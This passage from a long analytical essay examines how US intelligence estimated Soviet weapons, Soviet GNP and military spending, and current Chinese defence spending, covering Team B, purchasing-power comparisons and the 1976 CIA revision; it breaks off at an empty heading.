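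Wohlstetter's objection to the term "arms race" outlasted the dispute over numbers. Gray (1982), in *Understanding the Arms Race*, agreed that the term misled as much as it informed, but thought the popular belief in a race was not unreasonable because each side watched the other's weapons so closely.

### Team B

The low forecasts of the 1960s had also damaged trust in the estimates. In August 1975 the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel of outsiders, asked President Ford to authorize a competing analysis of the agencies' secret data. William Colby, then Director of Central Intelligence, resisted the request, but his successor, George Bush, agreed to it in 1976.

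The exercise involved three outside panels, according to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode* (1978). Two studied missile accuracy and air defence, and had a useful exchange with the agencies. The third, led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, studied Soviet objectives and is the one people usually mean by "Team B". It was asked to determine whether "a good case could be made" that Soviet aims were more ambitious than the agencies thought, so it was unlikely to report that the threat was smaller.

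The committee thought outside review was legitimate but concluded that the panel's membership had predetermined its findings. The agencies had also sent relatively junior analysts to debate well-known authorities. Senator Gary Hart called the exercise "little more than a camouflage for a political effort". Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan replied that critics are supposed to disagree with what they criticize, and that a similar exercise in 1962 might have recruited sceptics of the missile gap. Senator Malcolm Wallop objected that the committee could not assess the quality of the two analyses while refusing to judge which was correct.

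Team B's *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976) argued that US intelligence agencies had consistently underestimated Soviet programmes, and that mirror-imaging was perhaps the gravest cause. Americans thought of nuclear war as mutual suicide, so analysts assumed that Soviet leaders did too. According to the report, those leaders thought they could fight and win a nuclear war, and wanted as much superiority as they could get. It warned that the threat might peak as early as 1980 to 1983.

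Garthoff concludes that virtually all of Team B's criticisms proved wrong. He had drafted estimates in the late 1950s and was not a neutral judge, but Team B's specific forecasts were poor. The panel expected the Soviet Union to have 500 Backfire bombers by 1984, but it had 235. The panel also expected a mobile defence against ballistic missiles, which the Soviets never fielded. It worried that they would upgrade their SS-20 missiles to intercontinental range, but they did not. It saw no sign that economic problems were limiting the build-up, although Moscow had just slowed the growth of its military spending.

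Team B even treated missing evidence as a warning when American intelligence found no sign that the Soviets were developing a way to detect submarines without using sound. The Air Force had reasoned in much the same way about missiles supposedly hidden in monasteries.

Team B's claims about Soviet military planning were better supported. The National Security Archive, a research institute, published interviews with former senior Soviet defence officials in *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*. The interviews indicate that Soviet leaders did prepare to fight a nuclear war but recognized that it would be a catastrophe. Team B had treated the preparations as evidence that Soviet leaders thought they could win.

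Garthoff and Team B both accused the agencies of mirror-imaging, or projecting American ideas onto a rival, but they reached very different conclusions about what Moscow wanted. A critic who shows that analysts made this error still needs evidence of the rival's own ideas. Team B relied heavily on Soviet doctrine for that evidence.

The panel had little direct effect on the estimates, according to Garthoff. The agencies did raise their figures for Soviet missile accuracy, but because of Soviet flight tests in late 1977 and early 1978. By 1978 they expected Minuteman, the main American ICBM, to be vulnerable to a surprise attack by 1980 or 1981, a prospect that became known as the "window of vulnerability". In the mid-1980s, after discovering that they had overrated Soviet accuracy, the agencies moved the date to the early 1990s. Even an accurate Soviet force would probably have given Moscow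 little advantage, according to *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008), because the outcome of an attack was so uncertain and the United States had many other nuclear weapons.

### What separates the low guesses from the high ones

The high forecasts of the 1950s and the low ones of the 1960s both depended on how many weapons analysts thought Moscow needed. In the 1950s they overestimated that number and assumed that the Soviet Union would build about as fast as it could. In the 1960s they underestimated it and assumed that Moscow would stop once it had what they considered enough.

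Analysts can also guess too low because they underestimate what a rival can do. In July 1949 the CIA judged that the Soviet Union would most probably have an atomic bomb in mid-1953, and in mid-1950 at the earliest. Nobody doubted that Stalin wanted one, but analysts believed he was short of uranium. The Soviets tested a bomb on 29 August 1949. On 20 September, before American officials had announced the test, the CIA still gave 1953 as the most likely date. It then overcorrected, and in August 1950 it estimated that the Soviet Union had 25 bombs available. According to Garthoff, the Soviets had no stockpile of ready weapons at the time.

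Germany made a more damaging mistake in 1941, when its planners underestimated how quickly the Soviet Union could call up trained reservists and form new units. On 11 August, seven weeks after the invasion, the army's chief of staff, Franz Halder, wrote in his diary that the Germans had expected about 200 enemy divisions and had already counted 360. Many of the new divisions were weak, so the count overstated Soviet fighting strength, but they kept the Soviet Union in a war that Germany had expected to win within months.

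American forecasts of China's nuclear arsenal were too high for decades and then too low. Hans Kristensen and his colleagues at the Federation of American Scientists, who track nuclear forces, have compared some of these forecasts with later counts. In 1984 the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency projected that China could have more than 800 warheads by 1994. In 1999 the agency projected more than 460 by 2020. In 2020 the Pentagon put the actual stockpile in the low 200s and expected it to at least double within ten years. By the Pentagon's figures, it doubled in about two years, and it had passed 600 by mid-2024.

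Independent analysts had put China's 2020 nuclear stockpile higher than the Pentagon did, so some of the apparent growth may reflect a corrected count. The Pentagon reported in December 2025 that Chinese warhead production had slowed, but it still expected China to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030. China would need to add about 65 a year to reach 1,000, compared with roughly 100 a year between 2020 and 2024.

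## How the CIA measured the Soviet economy

In the 1950s many American officials feared that the Soviet Union would overtake the United States in output as well as in weapons. Moscow published few economic statistics, and those it published exaggerated growth. The CIA therefore built its own accounts of the Soviet economy and maintained them until 1991. Critics later accused the agency of making that economy look two or three times larger than it was.

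### Counting Soviet output

The official Soviet measure of growth omitted most services and the wear on buildings and machines, which together made up about a quarter of output in 1970. It also hid inflation. As John Pitzer explains in the CIA's *USSR* (1982), a set of studies for Congress's Joint Economic Committee, factories could charge more for a new product until they had recovered the cost of developing it. Managers often changed an old product slightly, declared it new and raised its price, and Soviet statisticians counted the higher price as extra output. According to the official figures, output rose by 57 percent in constant prices from 1970 to 1979 but by only 51 percent in current prices. Prices would have had to fall by about 4 percent for both figures to be right, yet most Western studies found them rising.

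The CIA's economists avoided much of this problem by counting goods. They searched Soviet statistical handbooks, economic journals and newspapers for quantities such as tons of steel, and combined more than 300 industrial products into one index. They made similar indexes for farming, transport, trade and services. Where they could not find quantities, they used official rouble values, which overstated growth. Counts of machines, however, miss improvements in quality and so understate growth. The economists expected the two errors to at least partly offset each other.

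Adding tons of steel to litres of milk requires prices, but heavy taxes on some goods and subsidies on others distorted Soviet prices. The CIA adjusted them with a method that the Harvard economist Abram Bergson had developed. It subtracted the taxes, added the subsidies and replaced the profits planners had allowed with a uniform return on capital. Leaving profits aside, a coat that sold for 100 roubles, including 40 of tax, would count as 60 roubles, and meat that sold for 100 roubles but cost the state 150 to supply would count as 150.

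The adjusted prices determined how much each sector counted toward total growth. In 1980 industry produced 37 percent of Soviet GNP and agriculture 14 percent. If industry grew by 4 percent in a year, farm output fell by 10 percent and everything else grew by 3 percent, GNP would rise by about 1.5 percent. If farm output stayed level instead, GNP would rise by about 3 percent. Soviet farm output often fell in one year and recovered in the next, so the CIA's annual growth figures swung widely and one year's figure was a poor guide to the trend.

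### Dollar prices and rouble prices

To compare the Soviet economy with the American one, analysts matched a few hundred goods and services and worked out how many roubles bought what a dollar bought. Each item stood for a wider group, so that a man's suit, a shirt and a pair of overalls, for example, represented all men's clothing. The agency bought Soviet goods and asked American manufacturers of similar products to appraise them. It had no comparable prices for health care or education, so at first it compared wages, which meant assuming that a Soviet doctor did as much as an American one.

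These conversion rates were a form of purchasing power parity, and they had the index-number problem, meaning that the result depended on which country's prices the analysts used. Suppose the United States makes 100 tons of steel and 100 cars a year, and the Soviet Union makes 100 tons of steel and 20 cars. A ton of steel and a car each cost 1 dollar in the United States, while in the Soviet Union a ton of steel costs 1 rouble and a car costs 4 roubles.

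| | Steel | Cars | Total in dollar prices | Total in rouble prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 100 | 100 | 200 | 500 |
| Soviet Union | 100 | 20 | 120 | 180 |
| Soviet share | | | 60% | 36% |

Both shares are correct. The dollar comparison roughly measures how well each country can produce the Soviet mix of goods, and the rouble comparison how well each can produce the American mix. If American factories could switch from cars to steel at American prices, the United States could make 167 tons of steel and 33 cars, the same five-to-one mix as the Soviet Union's. Soviet output is 60 percent of that. If Soviet factories could switch from steel to cars at Soviet prices, the Soviet Union could make 36 tons of steel and 36 cars, which is 36 percent of American output.

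The CIA usually quoted the geometric mean of the two shares, which is the square root of their product. In this example it is 46 percent.

In the early 1960s, Rush Greenslade's *Rubles Versus Dollars* explained to his CIA colleagues that an economy nearly always looks larger in another country's prices than in its own, because countries tend to make more of whatever is cheap at home. For 1960, Greenslade put Soviet GNP at 33 percent of American GNP in rouble prices, 66 percent in dollar prices and 47 percent by the geometric mean of the two. A comparison of Italy with the United States gave about as wide a gap, so odd Soviet prices were not the main cause.

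The total also hid how differently the two countries used their output. Measured in roubles, Soviet consumption was 25 percent of American consumption, while Soviet investment was 87 percent of American investment. Measured in dollars, the figures were 45 percent and 131 percent. Greenslade thought these separate comparisons were far more useful to policymakers than the total.

Abraham Becker of RAND argued in 1960 that the mean matched no real price system, and that the agency should cite both figures equally. Greenslade replied that both figures were "equally incorrect", since using either figure meant assuming that a whole country could switch to another's mix of goods without any change in costs. Using the mean meant assuming only that both countries could move part of the way.

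The choice of prices could also move the overtaking date by decades. This is the year in which a faster-growing economy is projected to pass a larger one. Suppose the Soviet economy grew by 6 percent a year from 1960 and the American economy by 2.8 percent, as it had in Eisenhower's second term. If Soviet output started at 66 percent of American output, the Soviet Union would overtake the United States in about 1974. If it started at 47 percent, the date would be about 1985, and at 33 percent, about 1996.

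Measured growth also depends on which year's prices are used. Greenslade cited calculations that Soviet output grew by 98 percent from 1928 to 1937 in 1926–27 prices, but by only 50 percent in 1937 prices.

### What the comparison missed

CIA analysts tried to match goods of equal quality, pairing an average Soviet suit with an American suit well below the American average. But they could not measure variety, or whether a shop had the right size in stock. They also counted every tractor a factory made, even if no farm had a use for it. Greenslade noted that a pound of ground beef counted the same whether the shopper got quick service in an air-conditioned store or stood in a long queue among flies.

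These omissions made the Soviet economy look larger, and the agency's comparison papers described their figures as an "upper bound". James Noren, in *CIA's Analysis of the Soviet Economy*, calls some of the agency's adjustments for quality fairly arbitrary. In 1966 its analysts lowered the Soviet share to allow for poorer durable goods and less productive workers in health and education. In 1979 they used a wider sample of prices and estimated 60 percent for 1976, the highest of the agency's main estimates. The accounts also did not fully include private and illegal business, which made the Soviet economy look smaller.

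The table shows several of the agency's estimates, all geometric means.

| Year measured | Soviet GNP as a share of American GNP | Year of estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1955 | 38% | 1959 |
| 1960 | 49% | 1984 |
| 1961 | 48% | 1970 |
| 1969 | 51% | 1970 |
| 1975 | 58% | 1984 |
| 1976 | 60% | 1979 |
| 1983 | 55% | 1984 |
| 1989 | about 50% | 1990 |

Some of the change between rows comes from new price data, so the fairest comparison is within a single study. In the agency's 1984 estimates, the Soviet share rose nine percentage points between 1960 and 1975 and then began to fall.

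### The alarm of the late 1950s

In a 1958 speech the CIA's director, Allen Dulles, described Soviet economic growth as the most serious challenge the United States had faced in peacetime. The following year he told a congressional committee that if Soviet industry kept growing by 8 or 9 percent a year, the gap would be "dangerously narrowed" by 1970 unless American industry grew faster. *Assessing Soviet Economic Performance During the Cold War* (Trachtenberg 2018) shows that many others shared his alarm. In his first presidential debate with Richard Nixon, Kennedy put Soviet output at 44 percent of America's and warned that it would one day reach 60, 70 or 80 percent.

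Dulles sounded more worried than his analysts' conclusions justified. They had judged that the Soviet plan for 1959–65 was infeasible and that the Soviet Union would not overtake the United States even if it met the targets. Dulles nevertheless testified that it could meet most of them. In 1954 the agency had projected that Soviet GNP would grow by 4.2 or 5.2 percent a year until 1975. In 1982 it estimated that the actual rate had been 5.1 percent. The long-range projection was more accurate than the extrapolation from a few very good years, although the agency was checking it against its own estimates.

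Soviet growth slowed suddenly, a change one specialist later compared to "a horse going lame". By the CIA's estimates, industrial growth fell from 8.6 percent a year in 1956–59 to 6.7 percent in 1960–63. In January 1964 the agency reported that the whole Soviet economy had grown by less than 2.5 percent a year in 1962 and 1963. It held a press conference, and President Lyndon Johnson sent a delegation to brief the European allies. American growth rose to 5.7 percent a year in the four years after Kennedy took office, so the earlier projection was wrong about both countries.

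Bad harvests had exaggerated the slowdown. In its 1982 accounts, the CIA estimated that growth had slowed only from 5.9 percent a year in 1956–60 to 5.0 percent in 1961–65. The longer decline came later, as growth fell to 3.7 percent in 1971–75 and 2.7 percent in 1976–80.

### The charge of a threefold exaggeration

Senator Moynihan, who wanted to abolish the CIA, made the best-known attack on these figures. He wrote in 1990 that the United States had "hugely overestimated" both the size and the growth of the Soviet economy for 40 years. He said the estimates of its size were roughly three times too high, and later claimed that the intelligence agencies "kept reporting that the economy was soaring".

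Others attacked the agency's judgement of the Soviet system. Igor Birman, an émigré economist, claimed that people began discussing Soviet economic problems only in 1981 or 1982. The economist Anders Åslund argued that if Soviet GNP had grown by nearly 2 percent a year in 1980–85, as the CIA estimated, Gorbachev would have had little need for urgent reform. Herbert Meyer, an assistant to the CIA director William Casey, thought an economy with worsening shortages could not grow as fast as the agency claimed.

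The critics could point to a secret 1987 CIA paper, *USSR*, which described "solid gains" since 1960 and an upturn in industrial growth in 1983–86. By the agency's figures, the Soviet economy grew faster than West Germany's or France's from 1981 to 1988, as the Deseret News' *How Strong Is Russia Really* complained in May 1990. By then, Soviet economists were offering lower estimates.

That summer, the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, was reviewing the CIA's estimates for the Senate. In *Status of GAO's Review of Estimates of the Soviet Economy*, Mendelowitz (1990) testified that the CIA had refused to meet his staff, hand over critiques of its methods or name the outside experts who had assessed them.

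The CIA's *World Factbook* for 1987 also became part of the case because it put West German GDP per head $100 below East Germany's. MacEachin explains in *CIA Assessments of the Soviet Union* that one analyst had converted East German output at purchasing power parity, while another had converted West German output at the market exchange rate for 1985, when the dollar was very strong. The figure was not the agency's considered view, since its own statistical handbook for the same year used one method for both countries and put West German output per head 32 percent higher.

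### How large was the Soviet economy?

If estimates of Soviet GNP were three times the true figure, Soviet GNP was less than a fifth of America's. Trachtenberg considers the evidence for this weak, partly because so small an economy could not have built the Soviet military. To match American defence spending, an economy one-sixth the size of America's would have had to spend six times as large a share of its output.

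The index-number problem can't explain a threefold error either. In 1989 the CIA wrote that Soviet GNP had once reached nearly 60 percent of American GNP, when the dollar and rouble figures were more than 25 points apart. The rouble figure was therefore probably in the 40s, more than twice what Moynihan's claim implies. Poor quality and waste would have to account for the rest of the gap.

Estimates of that effect vary. Noren, who had helped to produce the CIA's comparisons and so was defending his own work, thinks that realistic adjustments would not lower a Soviet share of 50 percent below 40 percent. Charles Wolf, a RAND economist who commented on Noren's paper, put the true share at no more than 30 percent. The CIA overestimated the size of the Soviet economy by up to a quarter if Noren is right and by at least two-thirds if Wolf is right, and neither error is close to threefold.

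The CIA tested its conversion rates by estimating Soviet GNP from physical indicators. The result for 1980 was $5,360 per person, compared with $5,600 by its usual method. The match supports the arithmetic, but physical indicators may miss poor quality just as the accounts did.

In 1991 the House intelligence committee asked a group of outside economists to review the CIA's work. James Millar, who chaired the group, reported that its members had found the dollar estimates misleading and the geometric means meaningless, much as Becker had argued 31 years earlier. The GAO's *Soviet Economy* (1991) recommended that the agency publish a range and collect new Soviet prices. The GAO later closed its recommendations on the grounds that the Soviet Union no longer existed.

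MacEachin accepts that the CIA almost certainly failed to allow fully for poor quality, but asks how the agency's message would have differed if it had put the Soviet share at a half or two-fifths instead of nearly 60 percent. The 1989 paper with the high figure also described the Soviet economy as more like Mexico's or Brazil's than a developed country's.

### How fast did it grow?

An economist can overestimate the size of an economy and still measure its growth correctly. If the CIA had valued every Soviet product at twice its true worth in every year, its growth rates would still have been right. They would have been too high only if the exaggeration grew over time because quality or waste got worse. If it had risen from 10 percent in 1960 to 40 percent in 1985, the agency would have overstated growth by about one percentage point a year.

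Wolf believed that the CIA had persistently overestimated Soviet growth by at least two points a year. That is hard to reconcile with the charge that it had always exaggerated the size of the economy. If the Soviet share was 30 percent in 1989 and relative growth had been two points a year slower than the CIA thought since 1960, the share in 1960 must have been about 52 percent, slightly more than the agency's own figure of 49 percent. Critics can argue either claim, but together they imply a surprisingly large Soviet economy in 1960.

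Angus Maddison, an authority on measuring national income, defended the CIA's growth estimates. In *Measuring the Performance of a Communist Command Economy* (1998), he considered them the best documented and most reasonable available, and thought that "unduly harsh criticism" had helped to end the CIA's work on them.

The figures were less precise than they looked. In 1982 the CIA's estimates of Soviet growth for 1966–75 averaged about 4.5 percent a year, but by 1987 its estimate for the same decade was 4.0 percent. The agency had by then switched from 1970 to 1982 prices, which may explain part of the difference, since using later prices usually lowers estimated growth. In *The CIA Vindicated*, Berkowitz and Richelson defend the agency's overall record but think it was chasing "false precision" when it tried to decide between growth of 2.0 and 2.5 percent.

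By the mid-1960s, the CIA and academic economists were reporting that Soviet growth was slowing, and the agency's growth estimate for each five-year plan after 1970 was lower than the last. Moynihan's claim that the agencies kept describing a soaring economy fits the late 1950s but not the 1970s or 1980s.

### Did the CIA see what was wrong?

The CIA's economists recognized early that the Soviet economy's main weakness was that it had grown largely by adding workers and machines. The agency usually assumed that each extra 1 percent of labour or of capital raised output by a fixed percentage. If those percentages were 0.75 for labour and 0.25 for capital, then labour growth of 2 percent a year and capital growth of 8 percent would raise output by 3.5 percent a year without any gain in efficiency. If labour growth fell to 0.5 percent, output growth would drop to about 2.4 percent. In 1964 the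 agency warned that Soviet industry could not keep adding labour and capital at past rates, and that industrial growth would keep slowing unless efficiency improved. In 1970 its analysts argued that even raising investment might not help, because each new machine was adding less to output than the one before.

The CIA's warnings about the Soviet economy were public. Trachtenberg lists *New York Times* headlines on Soviet economic trouble from 1964 onwards, including one in 1977 on a CIA forecast of a slowdown and another in 1983 on its finding of stagnation. These headlines contradict Birman's claim that nobody discussed the problem before 1981. The House's outside reviewers found most of the agency's reports through 1988 "accurate, illuminating, and timely", and found it hard to believe that anyone who had read its annual public reports could think they described a booming economy.

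MacEachin's answer to Åslund and Meyer is that GNP measures production, whether or not the goods are useful. Output can rise by nearly 2 percent a year while consumers face shortages and unwanted goods pile up in warehouses. The critics and the CIA therefore agreed about conditions in the Soviet Union but disagreed about what growth rate was consistent with them. Henry Rowen, who chaired the National Intelligence Council in the early 1980s, had pressed analysts to pay more attention to shortages and unsold goods.

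One of the agency's clear mistakes was its 1977 prediction that Soviet oil output would peak by the early 1980s at 550 to 600 million tons a year and then fall sharply. Output reached 616 million tons in 1983, dipped, and then rose to 624 million in 1987. The analysts were right about problems in the oilfields but underestimated both the reserves and Moscow's willingness to spend heavily in Siberia. Becker thinks this forecast and abrupt revisions to the agency's estimates of Soviet military spending did much to discredit the rest of its economic work. He also blames readers who treated GNP as a measure of living standards.

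Analysts were weaker at judging what economic decline would do to Soviet politics. In July 1984 the CIA thought the slowdown was unlikely to lead to widespread unrest or significant liberalization by 1990. Noren, who defends most of the economic work, concedes that these predictions were largely wrong. The 1985 NIE on Soviet domestic problems predicted that these problems would not threaten Communist rule in the foreseeable future. By 1989 the CIA was more pessimistic than the other agencies, which still expected the regime to cope. In November 1990 the CIA and the other agencies jointly judged that the Soviet Union "as we have known it is finished".

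## Estimating Soviet and Chinese military spending

The CIA also wanted to know what share of Soviet output went to the armed forces, so it needed a figure for defence spending as well as GNP. Moscow published a defence figure each year as a single line in the state budget. Beaver (2024), in *Cold War Lessons for Estimating the Chinese Defense Budget*, a paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation, notes that this line left out military research, security troops and nuclear warheads.

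Estimates that relied on the official Soviet figure were very low. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) based its early estimates on Soviet statistics and put Soviet spending at about $63 billion a year from 1970 to 1973, while the CIA estimated $129 billion to $136 billion. According to Beaver, SIPRI later raised its figures for the 1970s substantially without explaining why.

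### Pricing an army item by item

The CIA used direct costing, also called the building-block method. Analysts listed the Soviet forces' men, weapons and bases, and estimated how many of each Moscow was adding every year and what it took to keep them running. They then priced each item in dollars. For a T-72 tank, they worked out what every component would cost in the United States and what American workers would earn for assembling it. They multiplied the prices by the quantities and added up the results to estimate what the United States would have to spend to reproduce the whole Soviet effort.

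To find the burden of military spending on the Soviet economy, analysts had to convert the dollar prices into roubles. They knew few Soviet weapons prices, so they took most of their conversion rates from similar civilian goods. If a truck cost $10,000 in America and a comparable one cost 5,000 roubles in the Soviet Union, they might value a $200,000 armoured vehicle at 100,000 roubles. By the mid-1970s their last full list of Soviet civilian prices was about 20 years old, and they had been updating it with estimates of inflation.

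The dollar prices were useful for comparing weapons. In the 1960s the Pentagon used them to study whether the United States could protect its industry from a Soviet nuclear attack. As Noren recounts, the studies found that for every extra dollar Moscow spent on attacking forces, Washington would have to spend $3 to protect 70 percent of American industry.

Dollar prices were much more misleading for soldiers. Suppose the United States has 2 million soldiers, who cost $20,000 each, and 20,000 weapons at $2 million each. Its forces cost $80 billion. A rival with 4 million conscripts and 10,000 of the same weapons appears to spend $100 billion, a quarter more, because analysts price each conscript as an American volunteer. In the rival's own prices, a conscript might cost 2,000 roubles and a weapon 2 million. The rival's forces then cost 28 billion roubles and the American forces 44 billion,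 so the rival appears to spend about a third less. This index-number problem is severe for armies because conscripts cost so little.

The method can also show growth where there is none. If Congress raises American soldiers' pay by 10 percent, the rival's estimated spending rises by $8 billion and American spending by $4 billion. The rival's apparent lead grows from $20 billion to $24 billion although neither army has changed.

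The CIA estimated that Soviet defence programmes in 1983 would have cost $235 billion in the United States, compared with American spending of $204 billion. The gap had been 50 percent in 1976. Part of the gap reflected real differences in the number of weapons each side bought, and part came from pricing Soviet conscripts at American wages.

### The revision of 1976

In May 1976 the CIA announced that the Soviet Union was spending far more roubles on defence than it had thought. According to Noren, the agency raised its estimate of defence's share of Soviet GNP since 1970 from less than 8 percent to between 11 and 13 percent. It also raised its estimate of the growth in spending from 3 percent a year to between 4 and 5 percent.

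*The CIA's Goof in Assessing the Soviets* (1977), a *Business Week* investigation, compared the old and new estimates for 1975 by category.

| Soviet defence spending in 1975 | Old estimate (billion roubles) | New estimate (billion roubles) |
|---|---|---|
| Research and testing | 9.2 | 10.0 |
| Pay, food and personal equipment | 8.5 | 10.5 |
| Maintenance and operations | 4.3 | 11.0 |
| Weapons and military construction | 5.5 | 21.0 |
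| Total | 27.5 | 52.5 |

According to the magazine, the CIA revised its estimate of Soviet military spending in two stages. By late 1974, critics in the State Department, the Pentagon and outside government had gathered evidence against its figures. They had secretly obtained prices for some Soviet military goods, including ships, and Israel had captured Soviet weapons in the 1973 war that were more advanced than expected. The CIA and the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) set up a joint task force, which raised the share for weapons and construction from 20 to 40 percent of the total. But it also lowered its estimates for the other categories, so the total barely changed.

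Then an analyst from each agency obtained classified Soviet assessments of Soviet defence spending. These indicated that the CIA's total for 1970 was about half the true figure. Daniel Graham, a former head of the DIA and a member of Team B, claimed that CIA officials had wanted to "squelch the evidence" and accepted it only because James Schlesinger, the defence secretary, insisted on a review of the documents' authenticity.

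About 90 percent of the increase in the CIA's estimate came from what the agency called "changes in our understanding of ruble prices and costs". The documents did not show that the Soviet Union had more weapons than the agency had counted. Suppose analysts had estimated that a Soviet factory built a tank for 100,000 rubles, and Moscow's own accounts showed 200,000. The army would have the same number of tanks, of the same quality, and building them in the United States would cost the same number of dollars, but they would take up twice as much of Soviet output as analysts had believed. Ed Proctor, who had challenged the Air Force's bomber estimates in the 1950s and was now the CIA's deputy director for intelligence, told Congress that Soviet military industry was about half as efficient as the agency had thought.

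The revision therefore had mixed implications for judging Soviet strength. Moscow was evidently willing to give up more for its forces than Washington had realized, but it was getting less for each rouble and its economy was under more strain.

*Business Week* doubted that inefficiency explained the whole increase. The estimate for weapons and construction had risen nearly fourfold, but halving the assumed efficiency of arms factories would only double it. To explain the rest, arms factories would have to be a quarter as efficient as analysts had believed, and so only half as efficient as civilian ones, which nobody thought likely. William Lee, a former CIA analyst, suspected that the agency was also underestimating what Soviet weapons would cost to build in America. The rise is less puzzling if the task force had already doubled the weapons figure by moving roubles from other categories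 before the documents doubled the total. But it may have moved them because it thought Soviet weapons were better or more numerous than the CIA had assumed, so the revision probably was not purely about prices.

The old prices had also created a false trend. Before 1976 the CIA's figures showed the defence burden falling by about half between the mid-1950s and the mid-1970s. The CIA's *Intelligence Assessment Prepared in the Central Intelligence Agency* shows it almost constant from 1967 to 1977, at 11 to 12 percent of GNP on American definitions of defence and 12 to 13 percent on a broader one. Outdated conversion rates had misled anyone who read the earlier decline as a sign that Soviet leaders were turning to civilian needs.

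The CIA then erred in the opposite direction, expecting for several years after the revision that Soviet defence spending would keep growing by 4 to 5 percent a year. An April 1981 study drawing on more than 40 research projects concluded that spending would have to rise throughout the 1980s to support the programmes under way. When analysts rechecked their figures in 1982, they found that spending on new weapons had been flat since 1975. The agency published this finding in 1983, over strong resistance from its own senior officials and the Pentagon, as President Ronald Reagan's military build-up was accelerating.

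Estimates of the Soviet defence burden kept rising despite the slowdown in arms growth. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Arms Growth Slows* reported in 1986 that the CIA and the DIA now dated the slowdown from 1974, but put defence at 15 to 17 percent of GNP in the early 1980s. Noren's later figures, in 1982 prices, range from 14 to 16 percent for 1960 to 1990. The estimates had settled at about twice the level the CIA reported before 1976.

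### Estimates of China's spending

China's published defence budget also omits some military spending. The official figure for 2024 was 1.67 trillion yuan, or $232 billion at the market exchange rate. Outside estimates range from about a third higher to three times as high.

SIPRI no longer relies on official totals. It adds items that the Chinese budget leaves out, then converts the result at the market exchange rate. The Pentagon's December 2024 annual report on the Chinese military put actual spending at 40 to 90 percent above the official figure. In *Estimating China's Defense Spending*, Fravel, Gilboy and Heginbotham (2024) calculated their own estimate because they thought the highest ones were badly exaggerated.

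Johns Hopkins APL (2025), a university laboratory that does research for the US military, built its own index of military costs and got a much higher figure. The best-known high estimate came from Dan Sullivan, a Republican senator, who said in 2023 that China was probably spending close to $700 billion. According to Beaver, the number came from an internal US government document. Outsiders cannot check it because the method used to calculate it is not public.

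| Estimate | Year covered | Billion dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Official Chinese budget | 2024 | 232 |
| SIPRI | 2024 | 314 |
| Pentagon | 2024 | 330–450 |
| Fravel and colleagues | 2024 | 471 |
| Johns Hopkins APL | 2020 | about 500 |
| Senator Sullivan | 2023 | about 700 |

Most of the disagreement comes from two choices: what to count as military spending, and how to convert yuan into dollars.

### Which spending to count

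Fravel and colleagues added about 726 billion yuan of spending outside China's official budget. The largest items were pensions and support for military families (267 billion), extra military research (251 billion) and the People's Armed Police, a paramilitary force (184 billion). They left out nuclear warheads, space and intelligence for both countries. Some of the additions are rough estimates. China has never published its total military research spending in one place, so the researchers estimated it partly from science yearbooks and partly by checking against SIPRI.

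The United States also spends heavily on defence outside the Pentagon's budget. In 2024 the Department of Veterans Affairs spent $369 billion and the Department of Homeland Security, which includes the Coast Guard, spent $104 billion. Adding these to the Pentagon's $846 billion gives about $1.3 trillion. China's $471 billion is 36 percent of that total but 56 percent of the Pentagon's budget alone. Counting police and pensions for China but not for the United States can therefore inflate China's relative spending by about half.

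Some comparisons of Chinese and American military spending count different things for each country. A 2020 Heritage Foundation study put Chinese spending at 87 percent of America's, but it excluded research from the American budget and included it in the Chinese figure. A 2023 Senate bill proposed counting Chinese civilian technology programmes with military uses, but not American ones.

The broad American total can reasonably be criticized for including hospital care for veterans of past wars, which adds little to present strength. But removing veterans' spending from both countries' totals changes the comparison only modestly. China's total falls to about $392 billion and the American total to between $860 billion and $950 billion, depending on how much of Homeland Security counts. The ratio of Chinese to American spending rises to between 41 and 46 percent.

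### Which prices to use

The second choice is the purchasing power parity (PPP) rate, which adjusts for lower prices in China. *China Defense Spending Estimate Method*, the appendix to Fravel, Gilboy and Heginbotham (2024), gives the rate applied to each spending category. It splits the official budget into these categories in the proportions that China last reported to the United Nations, in 2020.

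| Category | Billion yuan | Yuan per dollar (PPP) | Billion dollars, market rate | Billion dollars, PPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personnel | 494.3 | 3.38 | 68.7 | 146.5 |
| Operations and training | 554.4 | 5.14 | 77.0 | 107.8 |
| Equipment | 621.2 | 9.33 | 86.3 | 66.6 |
| People's Armed Police | 183.7 | 5.95 | 25.5 | 30.9 |
| Coast Guard | 19.3 | 5.95 | 2.7 | 3.2 |
| Military construction | 5.2 | 2.31 | 0.7 | 2.2 |
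| Pensions and family support | 267.2 | 3.38 | 37.1 | 79.2 |
| Extra research | 250.5 | 7.20 | 34.8 | 34.8 |
| Total | 2,396 | | 333 | 471 |

Each dollar figure is the yuan amount divided by the exchange rate, so a lower rate makes China's spending look larger. The market rate was 7.20 yuan per dollar.

For personnel, Fravel and colleagues averaged two conversion rates. The first, 2.7 yuan to the dollar, comes from comparing the monthly pay of an American sergeant with two years or less in the rank, about $2,730, with that of the Chinese equivalent, about 7,300 yuan. The second, 4.05, is the World Bank's rate for household consumption, which stands in for food, clothing and other benefits. For operations and training, they averaged the market rate, which suits fuel, with the rates for consumption and for the whole economy. For weapons, they used the World Bank's rate for machinery and equipment,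 9.33, which means China pays more for a comparable machine than the market exchange rate implies.

Of the $239 billion gap between China's official budget and the adjusted total, about $101 billion comes from counting more items and $138 billion from using PPP rates. Higher values for pay and pensions account for $120 billion of that $138 billion. The PPP adjustment therefore mostly reflects cheap Chinese labour, just as the CIA's dollar figures partly reflected cheap Soviet conscripts.

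The result depends heavily on the conversion rate used for soldiers. In 2019 the Australian economist Peter Robertson calculated a rate of 1.2 yuan to the dollar for Chinese military labour. Dividing the whole personnel category by 1.2 instead of 3.38 would alone raise the total from $471 billion to about $740 billion. Robertson has since lowered his estimates, but people still usually cite his 2019 work.

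Beaver similarly revalues China's 2021 personnel budget from $87 billion to $356 billion, because he finds that Chinese troops earn about a quarter of what their American counterparts do after an adjustment for skill. This is hard to reconcile with his estimate in the same paper that paying 2.3 million Chinese personnel at the American rate of about $90,000 each would have cost $210 billion in 2016. For the same number of personnel, $356 billion would be over $150,000 each, and American military pay did not rise nearly that much in five years.

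### The case for a higher figure

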